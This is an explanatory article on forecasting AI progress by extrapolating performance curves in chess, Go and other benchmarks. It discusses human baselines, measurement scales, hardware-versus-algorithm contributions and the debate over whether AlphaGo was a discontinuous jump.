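# Projecting AI progress in games, speech, vision and navigation, and whether breakthroughs come faster or slower

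## How progress in an AI domain is charted and projected

Trend extrapolation is a forecasting method that fits a line or curve to past results and extends it into the future. In artificial intelligence (AI), forecasters use it to estimate the year in which machines will match humans at a given task. They start with a progress curve, which plots the best score any system has reached on the task against time or against an input such as computing power or training data. They also need a human baseline, which is a measured human score on the task. The crossing date is the date on which the extended curve meets that baseline.

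Researchers have drawn progress curves for chess, Go, video games, speech recognition, image recognition, navigation and many other tasks. In several of these domains, machines have since passed the baseline, so researchers can check old projections against what happened. The curves are also evidence about whether AI breakthroughs are becoming more or less frequent, since a large breakthrough should appear as a discontinuity, a jump well above the earlier trend.

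### From scores to a date

A projection takes four steps. The forecaster chooses a measure of performance, plots the best result for each year, fits a line through the points, and extends the line until it reaches the human baseline. If the line is straight, the last step is a division:

years remaining = (human baseline − current score) / yearly gain

Suppose the best program on a test scored 52 points in 2021, 56 in 2022 and 60 in 2023, and people average 80. The gap is 20 points and the yearly gain is 4, so a straight line through the scores reaches the human average in five years, in 2028. For a measure on which lower is better, such as an error rate, the number of years is the remaining excess over the human average divided by the yearly fall.

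Small changes to the inputs can move the projected date by years. If the true gain is 3 points a year rather than 4, the wait grows from five years to almost seven. If the forecaster compares the program with experts who score 92, the crossing date moves back to 2031. The slope is also harder to estimate from a short record, and many records are short. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that leading AI benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best systems score so close to the maximum that the test no longer shows progress.

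### The main measures

For games between two players, researchers mostly use the Elo rating, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised for human tournaments. It converts the gap between two players' ratings into an expected score, with a win worth 1 and a draw worth one half. A common form of the conversion is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where D is the stronger player's lead in points. A lead of 100 points gives 0.64. A lead of 200 gives 0.76, or about three wins in four. FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, publishes the same two values in its own conversion table. Only differences between ratings carry meaning: adding 500 points to everybody's rating would change no prediction. Nor does a rating earned against one pool of opponents transfer exactly to another, so a program that has only ever played other programs has no firm place on the human scale.

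Speech researchers measure mistakes with the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and inserted words in a transcript divided by the number of words spoken. If a speaker says 40 words and the transcript has two wrong words, one missing word and one inserted word, the rate is 4/40, or 10%. Because insertions count, a very bad transcript can score above 100%.

The best-known measure in image recognition is the top-5 error, which is the percentage of pictures for which the correct label is not among the five the system offers. The system is allowed five labels because a photograph may show several objects when the answer key names only one.

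Video games need a different device, because a good score in one game may be a poor one in another. The human-normalised score puts random play at 0% and a reference human at 100%:

human-normalised score = (program − random) / (human − random)

*Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) gives the reference scores for random play and human play that researchers have reused since 2015 for 26 Atari games. Programs are graded on a scale where random play is 0% and the human score is 100%. In Breakout, a bat-and-ball game, random play earns 1.7 points and the human 30.5, so a program with 16.1 points scores 50% and one with 59.3 scores 200%. In Pong, random play averages −20.7 and the human 14.6, but a perfect game ends 21–0, so no program can score more than 118%. Percentages are therefore hard to compare across games.

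### Which humans, under which conditions

The Atari results also depend heavily on which humans the programs are compared with. The 2026 paper describes the reference values as professional scores. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) calls the same baseline a beginner's and compares it with the human world records for 58 games. On the usual scale, where the baseline counts as 100%, the record holders had a median score of about 4,400% and Rainbow, then a leading program, had a median of 200%. On a scale where the world record counts as 100%, Rainbow's median fell to about 4%, and it beat the record in two games.

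The human baseline depends on the test conditions, even when the questions are the same. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected answers from 153 people to 960 questions about pictures. The study varied how long the picture stayed on the screen (80 milliseconds, or as long as the participant liked) and whether the question came before or after it. People answered 67% of the questions correctly when they saw the picture for 80 milliseconds and then read the question, and 81% when they read the question first and had unlimited time with the picture. On one benchmark the difference was 24 points. Of 20 AI models given the same questions, 13 beat people in the first condition and 6 beat people in the second.

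For a program that gains 4 points a year, as in the invented example above, a 14-point difference in the baseline equals three and a half years of progress. Readers can seldom correct for this. Kang and colleagues checked 101 reports that introduced benchmarks of this kind. Of these, 52 gave no human score, and only one of the other 49 stated a time limit. The score in their own best condition is not a ceiling on human ability either, because participants could not zoom in and some details may have been too small to see.

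### Why the scale matters

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, pointed out that progress that slows on one measure always speeds up on some other. In her example, a chess program's speed keeps doubling, so the number of board positions it examines grows exponentially. The number of moves it can look ahead grows only with the logarithm of its speed, and its Elo rating rises in a roughly straight line.

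Grace cites older estimates that a sixfold increase in speed let a program search one level deeper, and that each extra level added about 200 Elo points for programs rated between 1,400 and 2,000. By these estimates, a program had to become 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 times faster to climb from 1,400 to 2,000. Progress that looks exponential when charted by speed would therefore look linear when charted by rating.

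Error rates produce the opposite illusion. Take an invented system that halves its errors every year:

| Year | Error | Accuracy | Accuracy gained | Error on a log scale (base 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% | – | 3.32 |
| 2 | 5% | 95% | 5 points | 2.32 |
| 3 | 2.5% | 97.5% | 2.5 points | 1.32 |

When an error rate halves every year, it falls by one unit a year on a base-2 log scale, so progress looks steady. On a chart of accuracy, the same progress looks like a slowdown because each year's gain is half the previous year's.

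The choice of scale also changes the projected date for reaching the human baseline. If that baseline is an error of 1%, which is zero on the log scale, the log trend reaches it in 1.32 years, or about 16 months. A straight line through the accuracy figures rises by an average of 3.75 points a year and has 1.5 points to go, so it reaches the baseline in about five months. Three months later it passes 100%, which is impossible. The log trend never reaches zero error, but it eventually falls below the floor that a real test usually has because part of the answer key is wrong or ambiguous.

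The right scale depends on the question. In machine translation, Grace argued, an extra percentage point of accuracy probably adds much more usefulness at around 90% than at around 30%. For predicting when performance will reach a given level, the natural choice is a scale on which past progress was linear. With only three or four data points, however, several scales may look equally linear but give different dates.

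### Grace's survey of six areas

Katja Grace wrote her report as a visiting fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI. She wanted to know how fast AI might improve once it could do the work of AI researchers, when further progress might depend largely on better algorithms. To find out, she looked at how quickly and smoothly existing algorithms had improved, and whether the improvements came from large insights or from tinkering.

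It was one of the first systematic collections of such curves. Thompson and Sherry (2022), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*, claimed the first comprehensive analysis for their own study, which drew on 57 textbooks and 1,137 research papers, and they counted Grace's among earlier work on particular algorithms. Her six areas were:

- Boolean satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true
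- game playing (chess and Go)
- the factoring of large numbers
- physics simulations
- operations research, chiefly optimisation problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers
- machine learning, including speech and vision

MIRI's announcement, *“Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains” Released*, defined algorithmic progress as better performance from a fixed amount of hardware. More recent work often holds performance fixed instead. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines algorithmic progress as a fall in the computing power needed to train a system to the same level of capability.

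Grace estimated how much algorithms had contributed to progress in an area by taking the overall improvement and subtracting a rough estimate of the contribution from faster hardware. Her main finding was that gains from algorithms had been 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware. If the two add up to the total, algorithms contributed between a third and a half of it. She also found that improvement tended to be incremental and fairly smooth on the scale of years.

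These are loose estimates. Grace called her paper a collection of first glances, described the evidence on chess hardware as very noisy, and could not separate the contributions of hardware and algorithms for factoring. She found steeply diminishing progress in machine learning, but she measured it in percentage accuracy, and on that scale a steady halving of errors looks like a slowdown. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeated the 50–100% range "with low confidence" and without newer data.

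Grace's warnings about selection have held up better than the figure. People tend to write about problems on which progress has been unusually fast, sometimes to make a point. The satisfiability data show that this effect can be large. In regular competitions, where all programs run on the same hardware, performance improved by 5 to 15% a year. Grace compared these results with a collection of problems that one researcher had picked afterwards to illustrate rapid progress. One problem took 1,805 seconds in 1994 and 0.01 seconds in 2001, on hardware she could not identify. Even that collection included a problem that no program of the period solved within the time limit. Grace advised trusting competitions over retrospective accounts, and preferring problems chosen before anyone knew how progress would go.

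Grace had a related worry about tasks that are easy to measure. Developers work to improve the benchmark score, so the score may improve faster than the ability it is meant to measure. For example, testing speech recognition on a fixed set of recordings is much easier than testing it everywhere people might want to use it. She expected curves based on easily measured tasks to overstate the progress that people care about, so a crossing date read off such a curve is likely to be too early as a forecast of practical use.

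### Modelling what drives the trend

The economist Robin Hanson, who saw Grace's report in draft, was puzzled that hardware and algorithms improved at roughly similar rates, since huge companies make chips while many small groups write algorithms. In *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms* he suggested that researchers may always have plenty of decent ideas but lack the computing power to try them. Better hardware would then lead to better algorithms, and if one slowed down, the other would too. If he was right, part of the progress Grace credited to algorithms was a delayed effect of hardware.

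*Modeling Progress in AI* (Brundage, 2015) argues that forecasters should model progress from its causes: hardware, training data and human effort. A curve of scores against years doesn't show why the scores rose. Faster machines improve the performance of an existing algorithm and also let researchers run more experiments in search of a better one. New software can in turn let a program run across more machines. To measure research effort, Brundage suggested a measure such as quality-adjusted research years, and noted that studies of other technologies had used funding.

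People also contribute by tuning a system to its task, and Brundage thought a given score represents more progress when it required less tuning. His example was DQN, a program from the company DeepMind that learned many Atari games without anyone adjusting its settings for each game.

A task has several "states of the art", such as the best result on an ordinary computer and the best result on the world's largest cluster. Differences in training data and expert tuning can divide them further. Each has its own curve and its own date for crossing a given performance threshold. A chart of record scores that ignores these differences may show a leap that came only from using a much bigger machine.

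Brundage described the structure of such a model but did not fit numbers to it. The invented test from earlier shows how the model could change a projection. Suppose the test's scores rose 4 points a year only because computing power doubled annually and each doubling added 4 points. If computing power begins to double only every two years, the remaining 20 points will take ten years and the crossing date will move to 2033, while a line through the old scores will still give 2028.

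## Chess: a steady trend that gave roughly the right date

Chess has one of the longest performance records of any AI task. Programs could play complete games by about 1957, and researchers have since estimated how the best of them would rate against human players. Grace put the gain at around 50 Elo points a year over the four decades to 2013. She also reports that in 1994 L. Stephen Coles calculated a gain of roughly 40 points a year since 1960. The earliest ratings are uncertain. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) starts from a program rated about 800 in 1957, a figure taken from a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose sources AI Impacts could not find.

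### Working out the date

According to Grace, the best programs of 1980 had ratings of about 2,000. Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists* gives world champion Garry Kasparov's rating in 1997 as 2,795. With 2,800 as the human baseline, programs had 800 points to gain. At 40 to 50 points a year, that would take 16 to 20 years, giving a date between 1996 and 2000. IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3½–2½ in New York in May 1997.

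This calculation benefits from hindsight. The champion in 1980, Anatoly Karpov, had a rating of about 2,700, and nobody reached 2,800 until Kasparov did in 1990. A forecaster who used Karpov's rating would have predicted 1994 or 1997. The error is small because top human ratings change slowly. ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026) lists the leading player in December 2026, Magnus Carlsen, at 2,804, almost the same as Kasparov's rating in 1997.

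It is less clear that machines became stronger than people in 1997. Deep Blue scored 58% against Kasparov, which corresponds to a lead of 58 Elo points. If Kasparov had won the last game instead of losing it, the same formula would have put Deep Blue 58 points behind. Six games are too few to show which player was stronger. Deep Blue was also an exceptional machine. IBM had built it for chess, and it examined more than 200 million positions a second.

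Ordinary computers took longer to surpass the best human players. The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) has ranked programs since 1984 by playing them against one another on standard hardware. AI Impacts uses the SSDF list to date the change to 2006, when Rybka 1.2 reached a rating of 2,902, above Kasparov's record of 2,851. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* dates it to 2005, with Shredder 9. These later dates fit the result of a 2003 match in which Kasparov drew 3–3 with Deep Junior, which evaluated about 3 million moves a second.

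The Swedish list therefore has its own curve and crossing date, as Brundage's argument about multiple states of the art suggests. Its first leader, in 1984, was a chess computer rated 1,631. The table extends each record at both slopes.

| Starting point | Human baseline | At 40 points a year | At 50 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best program of 1980, about 2,000 | 2,800 | 2000 | 1996 |
| Best program of 1980, about 2,000 | 2,700 | 1997 | 1994 |
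| SSDF leader of 1984, 1,631 | 2,800 | 2013 | 2007 |

A slope of 50 points a year gives a date one year too early for the strongest machines and one or two years too late for ordinary computers. The slower slope is less accurate, especially over the longer distance. SSDF ratings match the human scale only approximately, and an offset of 100 points would move the crossing date by two years.

Chess programs took decades to cross the human range, the span between a beginner and the best players. AI Impacts counts about 49 years, from 1957 to 2006, or 40 years if Deep Blue's win marks the end. It estimates that draughts programs took over 30 years to go from beginner to superhuman level. The slow progress helped forecasters because it gave them many years of data from below the baseline before they had to name a date.

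### The dates people announced

In 1958 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. They had no trend to extrapolate, since complete chess programs had existed for only about a year. To get from a rating of 800 to 2,800 in a decade, programs would have had to gain 200 points a year, at least four times their actual rate of improvement.

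David Levy, a Scottish international master, took the other side. In 1968 he bet John McCarthy and other AI researchers that no program would beat him in a match within ten years, and he won the bet in 1978. Levy relied on his own judgement of how badly programs played, but extrapolating the programs' ratings would also have supported his bet. Players with his title typically have ratings of around 2,400, and a trend line from 2,000 in 1980 reaches that level between 1988 and 1990. Levy lost a match to Deep Thought, the predecessor of Deep Blue, in 1989.

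In a book published in 1990, the inventor Ray Kurzweil extrapolated chess ratings to predict that a computer would beat the world champion by 1998. Programs were gaining about 45 points a year, while the best human rating hardly changed. Deep Blue won a year before his date. That is a good result for trend extrapolation, but Kurzweil was looking only eight years ahead, and a different result in one game would have made his prediction look too optimistic.

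### Why ratings rose so steadily

A classic chess program searches a tree of its possible moves, the replies to each, the answers to those replies, and so on. When it stops, it estimates which side is better off in each final position and picks the move that leads to the best outcome against good defence. Every extra level multiplies the number of positions, so a machine must be several times faster to look one move further ahead.

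In the 1970s the computer scientist Ken Thompson tried to isolate the effect of speed by playing versions of his chess program BELLE against each other. Each extra level of search depth added about 200 points, the figure cited earlier. A level requires a sixfold increase in speed, or 2.6 doublings, so each doubling added about 77 points. Above 2,000 points and seven levels, the gain per level shrank, and a later study by the chess researcher Monty Newborn found a similar decline.

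Levy and Newborn thought the historical record matched the BELLE figure even at higher ratings. They calculated that the best programs gained 200 points for each level that faster hardware added between 1978 and 1989. Grace doubted this because it would mean that software had contributed almost nothing for eleven years, and because the programs' ratings for most of that period were in the range where Thompson had found smaller gains.

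She roughly estimated that hardware accounted for about half of all progress in chess. A rule of thumb on chess programmers' forums, that doubling processor speed adds 60 points, gives a similar answer. If speed doubles every two years, hardware adds 30 points a year, which leaves 20 of the 50 points gained each year for better software.

The cleanest way to separate hardware gains from software gains is to run an old program on a new machine. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* describes a match between Rebel 6, a 1990s program, and a modern version of Stockfish, the leading open-source engine. Rebel lost all 1,000 games. It was more than 1,100 points lower on the rating list and could expect roughly one draw in 2,200 games, so the result gave no usable measure of the difference in strength.

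A comparison of Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021, worked better. Over those eight years, processors costing under $1,000 became about eight times faster at running the program. The old version needed 32 times the computing power to match the new one. That amounts to three doublings from hardware and five from software, so hardware contributed a little under 40% of the combined gain. The author's calculation, based on Elo points, puts hardware's share at 30–50%. All the games were fast, at 30 seconds or less, and the split could differ at tournament speed.

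With eight times the computing power, the old version gained 189 points, or 63 per doubling. That is close to the forum rule and not far below Thompson's 77, even though these programs were more than 1,000 points stronger than his. This similarity helps explain the straight line. Hardware speed doubled at regular intervals, each doubling added a similar number of points, and software added a comparable amount. A forecaster who extended the line was assuming that all of this would continue.

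### The jump of 2008

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* fitted a straight line to the Swedish ratings from 1984 to 2018 and found no discontinuities equal to ten years or more of normal progress. The largest jump, in 2008, was equal to four years.

The SSDF moved some programs from a 1,200 MHz computer to one with twice the processor speed and four times as many cores, running a 64-bit operating system. Around the same time, a new program, Deep Rybka 3, replaced an earlier Rybka at the top of the list. Constantin, in a review of AI progress across several tasks, attributed the jump to hardware. Grace also found large jumps in two other rating lists that had not changed their hardware, so the new program must have been responsible for part of the jump.

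She could also estimate how much of the jump came from hardware. The average program on the Swedish list gained 120 points from the new machines, roughly the amount by which the Swedish jump exceeded the others. Four years of progress at 50 points a year is 200 points, so hardware would explain more than half of the jump. The Swedish curve alone would have made the breakthrough in chess programming look more than twice its real size.

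The lists then showed almost no progress until 2013. Some programmers believed that open-source engines had sped up the field in those years. Robert Houdart said that his program Houdini, the top-rated in 2013, owed much of its strength to ideas from these engines. Grace found no sign that ratings in general had risen faster. Shared code may have let more people build strong engines without raising the top rating much.

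### Neural networks and today's ratings

Until the late 2010s, the best engines judged positions with rules that people wrote and tuned, for things such as material and king safety. Neural networks, which learn to judge positions from examples, began far behind. Constantin gives a rating of 2,412 for Giraffe, a neural-network engine that Matthew Lai built at Imperial College London in 2015. That was the level of ordinary engines in the late 1990s.

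Two years later DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, beat Stockfish in a match. DeepMind's graph puts AlphaZero's rating just below 3,500, at a time when Stockfish's was about 3,400. Critics objected that Stockfish had to play without its opening library and with a fixed minute for each move. Even at face value, a 100-point lead equals two years of progress at the old rate. Stockfish closed the gap without a neural network. Its developers rated Stockfish 11, released in January 2020, 150 points above the version that had lost.

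Later that year they added a small network that runs efficiently on an ordinary processor, an idea from programs that play shogi (Japanese chess). Against version 11, Stockfish 12 typically won at least ten times as many pairs of games as it lost. Doggers reported the gain in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*. A gain of 130 points equals between two and three years of the earlier trend. In 2024 the developers removed the last handwritten rules from Stockfish 16.1. The complete change of method produced gains, but none as large as the 2008 jump on the Swedish list.

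The newest version, Stockfish 19, came out in September 2026, and its developers report a gain of up to 44 points over version 18. The independent tester Pohl (2026) lists it at 3,905. That figure is on a different scale from Carlsen's rating, so the gap of some 1,100 points between them is not a true measure of the difference in strength. Pohl chose the 3,905 figure himself and calls the unit "Celo", for computer Elo, because he thinks no realistic human rating exists for programs this strong.

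Ratings also differ widely between lists. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 4,093 in Fischer Random, a form of chess with shuffled starting positions, and 3,829 in a related variant called Chess324. Pohl rates the same program at 3,875. A rating above 4,000 may therefore reflect the choice of list more than any new advance.

Stockfish's developers estimated in 2020 that version 11 could match the human champion with a thousandth of the champion's thinking time. A factor of 1,000 is about ten doublings. At 60 points per doubling, the program would be roughly 600 points ahead with equal time, or around 3,450 on the human scale. This figure is rough because the gain per doubling may shrink at higher levels.

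### Exponential inputs and linear ratings

In 2018 Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, used the linear rise in computer chess ratings to argue against a singularity, a runaway growth in machine intelligence. He pointed out that computer speed and algorithms had improved exponentially for decades while the ratings had risen only linearly, so exponential improvement in the inputs to AI need not bring exponential improvement in what it can do.

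Some readers replied that a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in quality. Constantin makes the same mathematical point. A lead of D points gives the stronger player odds of 10^(D/400) to 1, counting a draw as half a win. At 50 points a year, the odds against a fixed opponent grow tenfold every eight years, or 100,000-fold in 40 years.

Felten answered in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* that one could replace Elo with an exponential version that makes identical predictions, but that such conversions are always possible, so the question was which measure best captures skill. He chose Elo because chess officials had adopted it long before anyone argued about AI, and because the US Chess Federation divides players into classes that each span 200 points. A reader, Sami Liedes, objected that game results only put players in order, which makes every numerical scale arbitrary.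 Felten conceded that this was arguably right for chess, but said that other tasks have a natural measure, such as the error rate in image recognition.

If doubling a program's speed adds 60 rating points, it multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.4, the square root of two. The odds then grow with the square root of computing power, so a program needs about 100 times the power to improve them tenfold. Exponential growth in computing power therefore did produce exponential growth in the odds, but at a slower rate. The two sides disagree about whether ratings or odds are the better guide to intelligence, and chess alone can't settle that. The choice doesn't affect the crossing date, because players with equal ratings have even odds.

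Felten also forecast that the line would soon flatten on either scale, because the best engines were approaching perfect play. If a player makes a mistake on 1% of moves and a game lasts 50 moves, the player makes one mistake every two games on average and plays about half of all games perfectly. The player is even with a perfect opponent in those games, and so scores at least 25% overall. A player who scores 25% is rated only about 200 points below the opponent. Felten used Ken Regan's research on engines' error rates to estimate that perfect play would be rated around 3,600. At 50 points a year, AlphaZero and its rivals would reach that rating in a couple of years.

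Friedel (2026), in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, puts the upper limit on chess ratings at about 4,000. He assumes that chess is a draw with perfect play, as researchers proved draughts to be in 2007. Once both players can always force a draw, neither can pull ahead in the ratings. Engines already draw most of their games. Pohl starts engine games from unbalanced openings that make draws less likely, but of 27,000 games, 63% were still drawn and Black won 40 games.

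Growth has slowed, as Felten expected, but has not stopped. The top rating on the Swedish list was 3,529 in 2019 and 3,558 in July 2020. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2022-12* (2022) lists Stockfish 15 at 3,574, level with Stockfish 13 and one point behind the leader. In *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023), a neural-network engine called Lc0 became the first to pass 3,600, with a rating of 3,610 after 297 games. The top rating has risen by about 20 points a year since 2019.

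On Pohl's list, Stockfish gained 94 points between June 2023 and September 2026, or nearly 30 a year. Those games were mostly between versions of one program, which tends to exaggerate progress. For example, the gap between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13 was 631 points in the developers' own tests but 379 on a list with many different engines. Extending the slope of 50 points a year, which had worked well up to the human level, would have put the top program on the Swedish list at about 3,730 in May 2023, about 120 points too high.

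## Go: a slow trend, AlphaGo and the dispute over a jump

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A chess program can roughly estimate who is ahead by adding up the pieces, but Go stones are all alike, and whether a group survives may depend on moves far in the future. A typical Go position also has about 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess. The search methods that beat Kasparov at chess in 1997 therefore made little progress in Go.

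### One stone a year

Go players measure strength in ranks. Beginners start at about 30 kyu and work down to 1 kyu. Stronger amateurs then climb from 1 dan to 7 dan, and professionals have their own scale from 1 to 9 dan. Between amateurs, one rank is worth one handicap stone, an extra stone that the weaker player puts on the board before the game begins.

Grace found that programs gained about one stone a year over the three decades to 2013. The early part of that record is weak. David Fotland, who wrote the program The Many Faces of Go, warned that programs seldom entered human tournaments and so had no ratings. The Ing Challenge, which ran until 2000, gives firmer evidence. It paid prizes to programs that could beat trainee professionals with smaller and smaller handicaps. The trainees were in their early teens and played at about 6 dan. Programs gained a little under one stone a year,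 but unevenly. The winning handicap fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year and did not change over another three-year period. A program that needs 13 stones against a 6-dan player is at roughly 8 kyu, the level of a casual club player.

Better data came from KGS, an online server where programs earned ratings by playing many people. The program Zen19 gained close to one dan a year there from 2009 to 2013. Programmers could run their programs on any hardware, so the KGS ratings reflect both better software and more powerful machines.

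Much of this later progress came from Monte Carlo tree search, which the French programmer Rémi Coulom introduced in 2006 with his program Crazy Stone. The program plays the game out to the end thousands of times with largely random moves and records who won each time, instead of judging a position directly. Moves that lead to more wins get more of the later playouts, and the program builds a tree of replies beneath them, so the search gradually concentrates on the most promising lines. In *Go-bot, go*, Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014) suggested that this use of randomness might finally let computers master Go.

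More playouts make such a program stronger. In the tests Grace collected, doubling the computation added about 100 Elo points in the middle of the range, and the gain shrank with each further doubling. She thought hardware could account for around half of the progress in Go, much as in chess.

### The forecasts

In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita, who wrote the program Aya, extended the trend and predicted that programs would overtake the best humans in four years. *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016) reports this forecast and one from Michael Bowling, whose team had essentially solved a two-player form of poker. Bowling told Brundage in early 2015 that superhuman Go was at most five years away.

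Others expected a longer wait. Coulom said in 2014 that it would take "maybe ten years" for a machine to win without a handicap, and added that he did not like making predictions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a similar figure that year in his book *Superintelligence*, based on the trend of one dan a year. Feng-Hsiung Hsu, the chief engineer of Deep Blue, had also said ten years, but in 2007.

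| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Basis | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu | 2007 | judgement | about 2017 |
| Yamashita | 2011 | trend | 2015 |
| Coulom | 2014 | judgement | about 2024 |
| Bostrom | 2014 | trend | about 2024 |
| Bowling | 2015 | judgement | 2020 at the latest |

AlphaGo, a program from DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players in 2016 and the top-ranked player in 2017. Hsu's date was almost exactly right, although he had expected the winning program to use chess-style search. Yamashita's date was one or two years too early.

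The two trend forecasts extend similar lines but are nine years apart. One possible reason is the uneven spacing of human ranks. A program that reached 5 dan in 2012 and gained one rank a year would have two amateur ranks and nine professional ranks to climb, and would reach the top in 2023. But professional ranks are much closer together than amateur ones. By a traditional rule of thumb, three professional ranks equal one stone, so the whole climb is only about five stones, and at one stone a year the program would reach the top in 2017.

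A forecaster could also have used handicaps instead of ranks. In March 2014 Crazy Stone beat Norimoto Yoda, a 9-dan professional, with a four-stone handicap. If programs had improved by one stone a year, one would have beaten him on even terms in 2018, six years earlier than Coulom, Crazy Stone's developer, had guessed.

However, progress on KGS had slowed after 2011, and Brundage thought Yamashita would probably have predicted a later date if he had repeated his forecast in early 2015. Brundage also disputed the claim that experts as a group had been surprised, because nobody had surveyed them properly. About a year before AlphaGo's first win became public, game-AI specialists at a gathering generally thought that a concerted effort by Google or a similar company could speed up progress.

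### Three matches

AlphaGo adds two neural networks to Monte Carlo tree search. A policy network picks out promising moves, so the search spends less time on bad ones. A value network estimates each side's chance of winning from a given position. DeepMind first trained the policy network to imitate strong players' games from the KGS Go server, then improved it by having it play against itself. Silver, Huang and colleagues found in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016) that the networks could match the leading Monte Carlo programs without any search.

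In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in formal games. This was the first time a program had beaten a professional on the full board without a handicap, a feat that Silver and colleagues described as "previously thought to be at least a decade away". Fan won two of five informal games, which allowed less time per move. Over all ten games AlphaGo scored 80%, which corresponds to a lead of 240 Elo points.

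Silver and Hassabis (2016) announced the result in *AlphaGo* on 27 January. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median probability that a program would beat a top player in 2016 rose from about 30% before the announcement to 90% after it. Forecasters gave AlphaGo a lower chance, 64%, of winning the match that DeepMind had arranged with Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the strongest players in the world. AlphaGo won that match in March by four games to one (The Christian Science Monitor, *What AlphaGo’s win could mean*).

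In May 2017 a newer version of AlphaGo won all three games against Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, points out that this result alone does not show that AlphaGo was the stronger player. She dates the crossing to 2017 because in October DeepMind described a version that had learned entirely by playing against itself and had beaten the May version in 89 games out of 100, a lead of about 360 Elo points. Even if the May version had only an 11% chance of beating Ke in a game, the October version would have been his equal.

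### How large was the jump?

Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo won 99.8% of its games against other programs. The Elo formula converts that win rate to a lead of almost 1,100 points, but this estimate depends on a single loss in 495 games. They rated Crazy Stone and Zen at about 1,900, AlphaGo on one machine at 2,890, and the multi-machine version that played Fan at 3,140. Jon Diamond, president of the British Go Association, called this a "large, sudden jump in strength".

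The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wrote in January 2016 that AlphaGo was at least a decade ahead of the trend. He has since cited it as evidence that AI can improve abruptly. In a passage quoted in Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, he argues that AlphaGo contained very little new technique, yet broke the trend in playing strength. A system with 19 of 20 key ideas need not have 95% of the ability of a system with all 20. If so, performance need not improve smoothly even when techniques accumulate smoothly.

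Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who expects more gradual progress, debated this with Yudkowsky in 2021. He estimated that programs had earlier improved by about 200 Elo points a year, and he counted 230 points as one stone. At that rate, AlphaGo's lead of some 1,200 points over Crazy Stone and Zen equalled six years of progress. But Christiano compared AlphaGo with the longer trend. Programs had reached 4 or 5 dan by 2012, and about four years later the version that beat Fan was four or five stones stronger, with one of those stones coming from extra computing power during play. By this comparison, AlphaGo was roughly on a trend of one stone a year, and its lead was so large partly because its rivals had fallen behind that trend.

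The later versions are harder to fit to the trend. Christiano estimated that the self-taught program of October 2017 was 3,200 points above the programs of 2012, which is 16 years of progress at the trend rate in only five years. He reduced the 11-year lead to about ten years to account for hardware and for the tendency of self-play to exaggerate rating gaps. So Christiano, the most prominent critic of Yudkowsky's reading, accepted a large departure from the trend, but one that DeepMind built up over several versions.

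Yudkowsky distrusted stones as a unit. He suspected that people could search for a measure that made the past look predictable, and asked what the chess curve would look like if it were drawn in pawn handicaps. Christiano replied, correctly, that the graph in stones was older than AlphaGo. The Ing Challenge had measured programs by handicap since the 1980s. Yudkowsky's stronger objection is that going from a 5-dan amateur to a 9-dan professional in four years is a huge leap by the standards of human players, even if it amounts to only a few stones.

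The blogger Scott Alexander summarised the debate in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. He sided with Yudkowsky on this example and called AlphaGo a truly discontinuous improvement. In *where the falling einstein meets the rising mouse*, he noted that Go programs had improved fairly gradually before AlphaGo.

AI Impacts found no jump of ten years or more in chess, but it has not published a conclusion about AlphaGo. The finished case studies in its collection (AI Impacts, 2015), last updated in 2021, do not include Go. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, also by AI Impacts, discusses a related claim that AlphaZero was a jump in the ability to play several games with one system. The AI Impacts researchers had not investigated this claim, but they said such a case would count for more if people had already been working to improve the measure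 that jumped.

### Hardware, people and data

The amount of effort behind AlphaGo is central to Brundage's case against a large jump. Individuals, pairs or small university groups had written most earlier Go programs. DeepMind had 15 to 20 people working on AlphaGo, a team closer in size to the one that built Deep Blue.

AlphaGo also had far more computing power than earlier Go programs. Its largest version used 1,920 ordinary processors (CPUs) and 280 graphics processors (GPUs), which are well suited to running neural networks. Brundage could find no earlier Go program that used more than about 36 CPUs. The smallest version of AlphaGo in DeepMind's tests, with 48 CPUs and one GPU, was rated around 2,200. Brundage called this only slightly above Crazy Stone and Zen, though the gap is close to 300 points, or more than one stone. He also thought this version was possibly no better than the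 newest version of Zen.

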